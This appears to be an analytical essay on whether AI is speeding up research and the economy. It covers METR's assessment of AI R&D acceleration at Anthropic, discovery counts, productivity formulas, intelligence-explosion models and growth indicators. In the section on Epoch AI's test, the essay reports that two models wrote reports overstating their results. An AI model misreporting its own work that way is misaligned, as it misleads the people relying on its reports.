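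One of the five things Todd listed to watch was whether Mythos would reach a horizon of about 6 hours at 80 percent reliability. METR added an early version of the model to its chart on 8 May, the same day it warned about long horizons. The trend since then has not become steeper, and it is more informative than one reading so close to the limit.

Todd also asked whether the next big releases would be above trend on the ECI. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra. The index rose by about 1.5 points a month between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, then by about 1.1 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out almost eleven months later. A comparison of three models is crude, but it shows no second acceleration across the industry. Anthropic may be an exception.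 Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises a METR assessment that found progress since October 2025 to be about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's help with research probably explains most of the speed-up.

Todd's third indicator was whether Anthropic's revenue would keep growing about tenfold a year or slow towards OpenAI's three- to fourfold growth. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for that quarter, about twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier. But quarter-over-quarter growth had slowed from about 144 percent to 47 percent. Four quarters at 47 percent would give less than fivefold growth, so revenue was moving towards the slower trend.

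Todd hoped for better estimates of uplift, meaning how many times more a worker gets done with AI than without it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that randomly gave people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. They had to speed up a program that trains a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. This is better evidence than a survey of researchers' impressions, but the experiment covered only one task and had no group working without AI.

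His last question was whether computing power would keep getting more expensive. Rental prices normally fall by about 30 percent a year, but they had risen by 30 percent in four months. Fortune reported that Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Computing power was evidently still scarce, but we can't tell from one company's bills whether market prices were still rising.

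The general-skills explanation fits the evidence worst, because doubling times have not kept shrinking as it predicted. Catching up and a burst of extra computing power both fit the industry-wide scores well, but neither rules out some contribution from AI-assisted research at Anthropic.

### Counting discoveries

Benchmarks measure what AI can do on tasks written for it. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* instead counts new results in public records, whether or not anyone credited AI with them. METR chose January 2026 as the date when AI's effects might become visible and looked for a change of slope, using data up to about early August.

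The clearest change was in software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers can exploit. METR's counts for four widely used sources of software give these annual rates:

| Software | Found in 2025 | Found in 2026 | Annual rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **cURL** (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | About 8 times |
| **OpenSSL** (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | About 11 times |
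| **Firefox** | 210 | 342 by 4 August | About 2.8 times |
| **Microsoft products** | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | About 2.5 times |

The share of flaws credited to AI varies widely. METR could confirm that AI found 18 of the 39 flaws in OpenSSL, but only 26 of Microsoft's 1,927 entries mention AI. Some of the rise in disclosed flaws could come from people looking harder, perhaps because they fear attackers with AI. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used rose by only 10 percent in one database in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while newly disclosed flaws rose by 45 percent. Many of the extra flaws may be unimportant, or attackers may not have used them yet.

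In mathematics, METR found some acceleration but had trouble measuring it. New combinatorics papers on the main preprint archive rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but a paper need not contain an important result. Lists of open problems are a better guide because mathematicians chose the problems in advance. Mathematicians solved 13 of the 100 problems on Ben Green's list between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. In roughly the first eight months of 2026, three more were at least partly resolved, two of them with AI. At the old rate, chance alone would produce three or more solutions in about one in eight periods of that length, so this was only weak evidence of acceleration.

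The case became much stronger in the autumn. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. METR quotes Anthropic's account, in which an employee who is not a mathematician prompted Claude to "take a real stab" at it. METR's tally of the Millennium Prize Problems does not yet include this proof. In early December Claude found a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that Anthropic's researchers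 confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers. Also in early December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, with a proof of the main result in the proof-checking language Lean, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026).

The Riemann hypothesis is on Hilbert's, Smale's and the Millennium lists, so its proof will shorten all three, but it is only one sign of acceleration. But the problems settled in November and December were famous long before anyone used AI on them, and nothing in the earlier record suggests that mathematicians would have settled them within a few weeks of each other without it. It is now fair to say that people and AI together are solving well-defined open problems much faster than before.

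This is good evidence for Clark's claim in mathematics, but weak evidence about sciences that need slow experiments. Even in mathematics, the faster rate may not last, because a new tool can clear a backlog of problems that happen to suit it, after which the rate falls again. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), so it made progress on about 9 percent. Giving the remaining 3,600 or so to later models would help test whether the faster rate lasts. If each new model solved a good share of what was left, the speedup would be due to more than a cleared backlog.

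METR found no such burst in optimisation, where researchers try to make a program faster or a solution better. It examined seven long-running records, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish, the speed of commercial planning software and the time needed to train a small language model. The rate of improvement did not clearly change in any of them. This puzzled METR, because AI companies often announce improvements of this kind. The explanation may be that fields differ in how much people spend on running AI, or in how well their problems suit it.

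Secrecy could also explain the difference. A person who finds a flaw in Firefox has good reason to report it, and a mathematician wants to publish a proof, but an AI company gains an advantage by keeping a faster training method to itself. The flat public record is therefore weak evidence of how quickly such methods are improving inside the companies.

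## Testing whether AI is speeding up its own development

AI companies keep their best training methods secret, so finding out whether AI is speeding up AI research requires looking inside a company. METR did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and estimated that progress there had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. The evidence for a faster pace is fairly good, but the evidence about the cause is weaker, and Anthropic has kept much of it confidential.

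### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published its findings on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

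The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

News reports and commentators disagree about which earlier period to use as the baseline. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) compares the present pace with that of a year ago, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares it with the previous twelve months. The closer summaries by Brinsa, Bot Mutiny and Mowshowitz all give a nineteen-month baseline, from March 2024 to October 2025. The choice of baseline could affect the result because Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a time before late 2025. If the slow period fell mostly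 in the last year of the nineteen-month baseline, a twelve-month comparison would exaggerate the acceleration.

Scores for unreleased models are a large part of the case. Mowshowitz points out that, with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and then continued at the old pace. METR also had scores for newer models that Anthropic used internally but had not released, which it dated by the day most employees could start using them. Including these models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump, and it raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure Anthropic had published with an earlier model.

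The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would leave almost nothing to explain, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Every capabilities index has this problem of unequal steps.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, making the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. In the second case, the combined figure is presumably a poorer guide to Anthropic's own pace. The public scores on Epoch's index show no second acceleration across the industry, which fits 1.4 better than 1.9.

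METR's overall judgement of "about twice" also drew on evidence it could not publish. The team was not unanimous, and METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. All these figures are for well-specified tasks, so they don't show that Anthropic's models are becoming useful twice as fast in work that is hard to score.

### How much of the increase came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. If so, Anthropic's pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the baseline instead of 1.9. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain and thought other causes had probably played a large part in the initial speedup in late 2025.

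Anthropic's researchers disagreed about the cause. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Neither researcher could observe what would have happened without AI, and METR had no comparison group to show it.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. But a company also needs computing power to test its researchers' ideas before it trains a large model. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that this experiment compute probably grew too. If AI lets each researcher test three times as many ideas, the company has a strong incentive to provide about three times as much computing power to test them.

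Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of the resulting progress. Applying this split to METR's 80 percent attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to experiment compute.

The calculation assumes that Anthropic could get the extra computing power without paying much more for each unit. But Anthropic blamed expensive short-term computing contracts for its third-quarter loss, so it may have expanded its experiments by less than the calculation assumes, which would put AI's share above 44 percent. If Anthropic bought more computing power because AI had made experiments more worthwhile, then AI set off the whole increase. Separating AI's direct contribution from that of added computing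 power still matters for what happens next, because a feedback loop that requires buying more chips in every cycle can go no faster than the company can buy them.

Outsiders can't settle this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. According to the report, Anthropic said it removed this evidence because it could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny lists the missing items, which include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The report adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the argument. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted many of METR's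 conclusions. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

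The public version of Anthropic's August risk report was less specific than the private version about how much AI was speeding up research. According to Brinsa, the public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Both versions are accurate, but readers of the public one could easily have imagined a much smaller effect. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

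Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to follow how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how companies allocate computing power. Figures on computing power would help test Tadepalli's explanation if they separated experiments from training.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

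Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimated that if AI had roughly doubled the overall pace of AI development, researchers must have become about ten times as productive. The productivity gain is much larger than the doubling because research labour is only one of several inputs.

Her calculation treats a model's capability as its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its software, so the growth rates of the two add. If the old pace was 1 and growing compute supplied a third of it, better software supplied the other two-thirds. For the pace to reach 2 while compute grows as before, software must supply 1⅔, which is 2.5 times its old contribution. If compute had supplied half the old pace, software would have to go from 0.5 to 1.5, a threefold increase. In general, if compute's share of the old pace was c, software progress must speed up by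 a factor of (2 − c)/(1 − c) to double the pace.

The factor rises quickly with c. Korinek's growth rates are fourfold a year for compute and 2.5-fold for algorithms. These rates imply that compute supplied about 60 percent of progress, so software would have to improve 3.5 times as fast.

Software progress depends on research labour and experiment compute. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that progress is proportional to the square root of their product. If experiment compute stays on its previous trend, tripling the speed of software progress takes nine times as much labour. To allow for uncertainty, she uses a range of two- to threefold software speed-ups, which take four to nine times as much labour.

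The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. The table below applies the same method to METR's estimate of 1.9 and to the two rates that METR said would not have surprised it. The calculation counts only the 80 percent of the increase that METR credits to AI, and assumes that compute supplied between a third and a half of earlier progress.

| Overall pace compared with the baseline | Pace with AI's share of the increase only | Software speed-up needed | Labour increase needed |
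|---|---|---|---|
| **1.3 times** | 1.24 times | 1.4 to 1.5 times | About 2 times |
| **1.9 times** | 1.72 times | 2.1 to 2.4 times | 4 to 6 times |
| **3 times** | 2.6 times | 3.4 to 4.2 times | 12 to 18 times |

These increases are only enough at the start, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and each further improvement then takes more work. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and computing power roughly made up for this. Anthropic can't hire people fast enough to sustain the new pace, so the extra labour has to come from AI, and AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain that pace. Cotra thinks the labour increase would have to be about tenfold after several months of faster progress, though she calls the number very uncertain.

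A tenfold increase in this sense is larger than the gain from hiring nine more people for every researcher, because ten people usually get less than ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares it to each researcher thinking, reading and typing ten times as fast, and so living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

She notes that Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure. In informal polls on the company's messaging system in October, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. The agreement is striking but only weakly supports the figure, because staff voted with emoji reactions, METR treated the result as very loose evidence, and people have been badly wrong about this kind of question before.

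### Why people misjudge their own speed-up

In early 2025 METR ran a trial with open-source software developers, randomly deciding for each task whether the developer could use AI. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, recalls in a note on Anthropic's productivity that the developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, when it had made them about 20 percent slower. The slowdown was partly due to inexperience with AI tools, and models have improved so much since then that it no longer applies. But the trial still shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

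METR could not simply repeat the trial with newer models, because developers were no longer willing to do enough work without AI. Their reluctance is a sign that AI helps, but it also biases the experiment. The people and tasks that AI helps most are the most likely to drop out, so a trial of the remainder would give too low an estimate of the speedup.

Surveys have partly filled the gap. In May 2026, METR (2026) reported that technical workers' median estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question, while their median estimate for speed was 3 times. They put the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR tentatively doubted the size of these estimates.

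The main reason to distrust figures like the 12-fold one is that an increase in speed can be much larger than the increase in value. A researcher who builds a chart in ten minutes instead of three hours has worked 18 times as fast. But if she would never have spent three hours on the chart, it was probably worth much less than three hours of her time. Kwa's colleagues at METR now produce a lot of barely useful code, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between all the tasks in a project.

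Companies can also read too much into small surveys. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used one to help argue that its model was not close to automating research. METR (2026) found that the results provided little evidence either way, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the report's conclusion, based on other evidence.

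In March 2026, the median estimate among Anthropic's staff was that AI had multiplied their output by four. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt took this strictly to mean that the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee work, without AI and without tiring, four hours for each hour that passed. He thought a gain that large was very unlikely. Cotra's tenfold estimate uses roughly the same meaning, so if she is right, either the models improved enormously in half a year or Greenblatt was wrong to doubt the fourfold gain.

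### What Anthropic's code can tell us

Counting code doesn't rely on people's own impressions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did from 2021 to 2025. Accounts differ on this baseline too. Kwa gives 2021 to 2024, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives 2024. The Next Web also reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's main codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025.

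Kwa uses a standard economic formula to estimate how much extra research this implies. In the formula, a researcher's output is proportional to code^β × (other work)^(1 − β), where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one half and AI helps only with coding, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

That estimate barely depends on how well coding can substitute for other work. If substitution is hard, researchers would shift their time to other tasks once coding became quick, so total code could rise eightfold only if coding had become extremely fast. If it is easy, researchers would spend more of the day coding, so a smaller speed-up would produce the same increase in code. The two effects nearly cancel when code output rises about eightfold, and the estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions. If AI speeds up unimportant code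 more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

The biggest weakness is the quality of the code. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, although the margin of error was wide. If the same is true at Anthropic, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold, and researchers' output has risen only about twofold. Kwa doubts that wordy code explains most of the recent growth. Code per person was 2.5 times the baseline at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and it rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the baseline in the next two quarters. His best guess is that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though some of his colleagues disagree.

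This is far below Cotra's figure. In Kwa's formula, even if code had risen tenfold by October, research output would rise tenfold only if everything else researchers do, including thinking and meetings, also went ten times faster. Under Greenblatt's formula, a 2.8-fold increase makes software progress about 1.8 times as fast. If compute supplied between a third and a half of earlier progress, the overall pace would be only about 1.4 to 1.5 times the old one. That is well short of a doubling but close to METR's estimate for all developers.

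Tadepalli's explanation could close much of the gap. If experiment compute rose above its old path by the same factor as labour, there would be no need to square the software figure. The table's middle row would then require labour to rise by only 2.1 to 2.4 times, before allowing for harder ideas, and Kwa's estimate is about that large. So a near doubling at Anthropic is believable without a tenfold gain in productivity, provided that the company also bought much more computing power for experiments. That computing power would then account for part of the near doubling.

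### Contrary evidence from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Epoch AI

If AI has sped up Anthropic's research this much, other leading companies should see something similar, since their models are not far behind. Google DeepMind looked for a speed-up and found no significant one. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

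Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, gave a different impression a few weeks later. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. Both statements can be true. If ideas are getting harder to find as quickly as AI is making researchers more productive, AI could be responsible for much of the progress while the pace stays the same. More frequent releases also don't necessarily mean faster improvement. A steady internal index is better evidence about the pace than a remark in an interview, so Google's experience still counts against a general acceleration.

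*Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026), a forum post about OpenAI's report on its own research, describes a similar pattern. Researchers' use of AI had risen by about 900 percent since July, and lines of code per contributor were up about eightfold, as at Anthropic, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. This suggests that writing code was not what limited the number of experiments. Computing power is a plausible limit. Research may still have sped up if experiments became larger or better chosen.

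In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models can come up with a good research idea themselves. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence that they could have invented it.

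Epoch's result rests on a single method, and Anthropic's internal models may be stronger than the ones Epoch tested. Kinniment and colleagues also report that public models are quickly improving at the skills AI research needs. Still, Epoch's result fits what METR saw at Anthropic, where AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". In April, Anthropic had likewise said that the speed-up was mainly in carrying out engineering work rather than in research judgement.

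Epoch's test is strong evidence that AI can't yet replace AI researchers, but it is compatible with AI making them much faster. The results from Google and OpenAI are harder to reconcile with METR's. The most likely explanations, each probably partly right, are that Anthropic gets more out of its AI than its rivals do, that Anthropic was partly catching up, and that the true acceleration is closer to 1.4 than 1.9.

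### What decides whether the feedback grows

Even a confirmed doubling would not show that progress will keep accelerating. Cotra warns that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, and Mowshowitz stresses that METR observed no bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious. He separates how soon AI will fully automate AI research from whether progress would then accelerate by itself. METR's findings made him expect full automation much sooner but only moderately changed his view of an intelligence explosion.

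He divides the feedback loop into three stages: better AI provides more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The first two stages fit into the earlier model of AI research, in which software quality A grows at a percentage rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. If labour is proportional to A^a and, with computing power fixed, research effort E is proportional to labour^w, then the growth rate is proportional to A^(awλ − β). Progress accelerates if awλ is larger than β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and slows if awλ is smaller.

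For example, suppose that doubling software quality gives a company four times as much research labour, and that this doubles its total effort. If λ is 1 and each doubling is 1.5 times as hard as the last, each will take three-quarters as long. Starting from twelve months, the doublings would take 12, 9, 6.75 months and so on, converging on a singularity after four years. If each doubling is instead three times as hard as the last, they would take 12, 18 and 27 months, and the feedback would fade. After the same number of doublings, AI does the same amount of research in both cases.

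Davidson thinks better AI increases labour much more than he had believed, and that labour raises total effort by more than some economists expected. They thought a shortage of computing power would keep extra labour from helping much, but he points out that labour growth sped up while computing power kept growing as before. His argument depends on Tadepalli being wrong, because if Anthropic's computing power for experiments rose along with its labour, we can learn little from the past year about what happens when labour grows and computing power doesn't.

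Bottlenecks could also appear later. In the example, w need not stay constant, because as research labour becomes plentiful, untested ideas pile up and each further increase in labour adds less. Some improvements may also work only in very large models, so researchers can't find them without ever larger training runs. METR said it saw no significant bottlenecks ahead, which is some evidence against these possibilities, but its analysis of bottlenecks is among the material Anthropic removed.

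The final stage, from effort to better AI, is even less certain. Some recent progress came easily because reinforcement learning had opened up new gains, and Davidson counts this as slight evidence that effort produces more progress than he thought. Anyone who accepts that progress is faster but denies that AI provided much of the labour has to conclude that improving AI is easier than it seemed, which also makes an intelligence explosion more likely. This doesn't follow if the faster progress came from a burst of computing power that the company can't keep repeating.

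Computing power is still growing, so progress could stay fast for some time even if the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. Kwa notes that computing power has been tripling every year, which under Greenblatt's formula multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year before counting any extra labour. Better evidence about the feedback would come from a period when each improvement arrived sooner than the last while a company's staff and computing power grew at their usual rates. No company has published a record of such a period.

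Anthropic writes of full self-improvement, "We are not there yet", and says it is not inevitable. Davidson thinks the feedback "could go either way", but that full automation would make AI progress two or three times faster even without an intelligence explosion.

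## Looking for a break in growth, productivity and interest rates

Even if AI has doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, the wider economy need not have changed yet. A new growth regime would eventually raise output and productivity, shift income from workers to the owners of capital, and probably raise interest rates. Some of these measures looked stronger in late 2026 than in the 2010s, but none has clearly departed from its past trend. Much of the strength also comes from building data centres, which would raise output for a while even if nobody found a good use for them.

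### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed six tests for whether growth is heading towards a singularity. A 2017 draft of the paper explains his reasoning in detail. Cheap computing does not by itself make an economy grow faster, because production also needs labour, energy and materials. The effect on growth depends on how easily firms can replace these with computers and software, which he calls information capital.

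Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose information capital becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to labour. With an elasticity of 1.25, firms use roughly 12.5 percent more of it per worker, so their spending on it rises relative to wages; with 0.8, they use only about 8 percent more, so that ratio falls. Information capital therefore takes a growing share of the economy if the elasticity stays above 1, but a shrinking share if it stays below 1, in which case further improvements in computing eventually hardly matter.

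Output grows at about α × (growth of effective capital) + (1 − α) × (growth of labour), where α is capital's share of income and "effective" capital counts improvements in quality as well as quantity. If effective capital grows by 10 percent a year and labour doesn't grow, output grows by 4 percent when α is 0.4 and by 8 percent when α is 0.8. Some of the extra output is invested in more capital, which raises growth again. Nordhaus simulated an economy with constant labour, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10 percent a year. Growth passed 20 percent a year, his threshold for a singularity, at about the time capital's share passed 80 percent. Wages rose very fast, although workers' share of income shrank towards zero.

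Each of the six tests looks for part of this process in American data:

| Test | Why it matters | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| **Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1** | Without it, better computers cannot take over production | Ambiguous: close to 1 |
| **Accelerating productivity growth** | This is the main prediction of the theory | Negative: growth peaked in the 1950s |
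| **Rising capital share of income** | Firms spend more on machines relative to wages | Positive, but 80 percent is due only around 2100 |
| **Accelerating capital-to-output ratio** | Effective capital piles up faster than output | Negative: the ratio fell slowly after 1960 |
| **Rising information share of capital** | Computers and software displace other capital | Positive, but more than a century away |
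| **Productivity gains that official figures miss** | Hidden gains should raise productivity in industries that use computers | Negative: no broad acceleration there |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was "not near", and he maintained that conclusion in 2021. His two positive tests deserve some caution. Housing or measurement error could explain part of the rise in capital's share, so he treated his figures as an upper bound. His dates for the singularity, a century or more away, come from extending recent trends. He called this method "primitive", and it is poorly suited to an event that, in theory, arrives through acceleration. The data also end around 2015, before modern AI.

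The trend Nordhaus found has continued. Workers' share of output in the nonfarm business sector was 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). If capital's share means everything that isn't pay, it was 47.3 percent. At his estimated pace of 0.47 percentage points a year, capital's share would take another 70 years to reach 80 percent.

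### How Stanford grades its indicators

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Transformation Tracker updates this approach each month. It keeps three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the information share of capital. The lab drops the elasticity test because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret. It also leaves out hidden productivity gains for now because, by definition, the standard accounts do not record them.

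The lab dropped the capital-to-output ratio because a transition could make it rise or fall, so we can't use it to tell whether one is happening. Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise as capital accumulated. The lab agrees that this could happen early on, but expects each unit of capital to eventually produce more and more output, which would make the ratio fall.

The lab adds output growth, labour productivity, the 10-year real interest rate (the rate after inflation), energy consumption and electricity generation. It also tracks the share of a good's price that goes to owners of capital along the whole supply chain. Suppose a maker of $1,000 servers pays $200 to its workers, keeps $300 as a return on its own capital and spends $500 on chips. If 80 percent of the chips' price goes to capital, the capital share for the server is 70 percent. At 100 percent, machines would be making machines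 with no paid human labour at any stage. The lab tracks this share for electronics and for whichever industry has the highest share.

Altogether there are 12 series, and the lab grades each one in five steps:

1. It converts shares to a scale without upper or lower limits, because a share can't exceed 100 percent.
2. It fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. The model lets a good or bad spell persist for some time.
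3. It uses the fitted model to generate many artificial histories and fits the model again to each. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the original fit was.
4. From each new fit, it simulates values for the years after 2019. It centres them on the trend's level in 2010, as though the trend had stopped there.
5. It compares the latest one-year average with the simulated range. A value at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one from the 80th up to the 95th as mild evidence. A value at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory evidence, and everything else is neutral.

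On 1 July 2026 the grades were as follows:

| Grade | Series |
|---|---|
| **Strong** | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| **Mild** | Real interest rate; information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
| **Neutral** | Output growth; total factor productivity growth; labour productivity growth; energy consumption; both supply-chain measures |
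| **Contradictory** | None |

The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". The three series that measure growth and productivity directly are all neutral.

### Why six high grades mean less than they seem to

If nothing has changed, each of the 12 series has a 20 percent chance of landing at or above the 80th percentile, so we would expect about 2.4 of them to land there, but six did. If the series were independent, six or more would land there by chance only about 2 percent of the time.

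The 12 series aren't independent. Three of them measure overlapping stocks of equipment, software and research, and output growth feeds directly into productivity growth. As a simple extreme, suppose the 12 series were really four independent measures, each counted three times. Six or more high grades would then occur by chance 18 percent of the time. The true figure depends on correlations that the lab has not published, but it is surely well above 2 percent.

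The choice of 2010 causes a bigger problem. Imagine a series that has risen by 0.2 points a year since 1997, with a typical deviation of 1 point around its trend. If the lab compares it with a flat line from 2010, the series will be 1.6 points above the line by 2018, which is roughly the 95th percentile. The lab would give it a strong grade before ChatGPT existed, even though its trend had not changed. Uncertainty about the fitted trend would delay this somewhat.

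Both strong grades seem to have arisen this way. In its notes, the lab describes capital's share and the share of software and R&D as continuing their "historical upward trend". It chose the flat line deliberately, so that the persistence of an old trend would count as evidence. This is defensible if a transition could grow out of decades of gradual automation. But the strong grades then show where the economy has moved since 2010 and can't show that anything changed when modern AI arrived. Comparing the data with the extended trend would be a better test for a break.

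One grade has changed since an earlier version of the tracker: real interest rates rose from neutral to mild. The lab still describes them as "elevated but not decisively outside of the historical distribution". A small movement near the 80th percentile is evidently enough to change a grade, so changes in the total count deserve little weight.

### Growth and productivity in 2026

The tracker's July grades came too early to include a strong third quarter. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, first estimated that quarter's growth at an annual rate of 3.4 percent. On 25 November BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised it to 4.3 percent, mainly because investment and consumer spending had been stronger than first estimated.

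An annual rate is how much the economy would grow if it kept up the same pace for a year. Wolfers (2026) explains in *Unpacking a Datapalooza* that the original 3.4 percent meant output had grown by only about 0.8 percent during the quarter. The revised figure means it grew by about 1.1 percent.

One quarter of growth is weak evidence of a trend. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) gives average growth of 3.1 percent since 1947, so the first estimate was ordinary and the revised one is good but well within past experience. Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports annual rates between 0.1 and 4.3 percent over the past seven quarters. Growth averaged about 2.3 percent over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026, below the long-run average.

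The second-quarter figure also changed a lot. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth at 1.5 percent, and a month later the agency raised it to 2.2 percent. The strong pace may not last. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, cites a running estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta of 2.9 percent growth in the fourth quarter.

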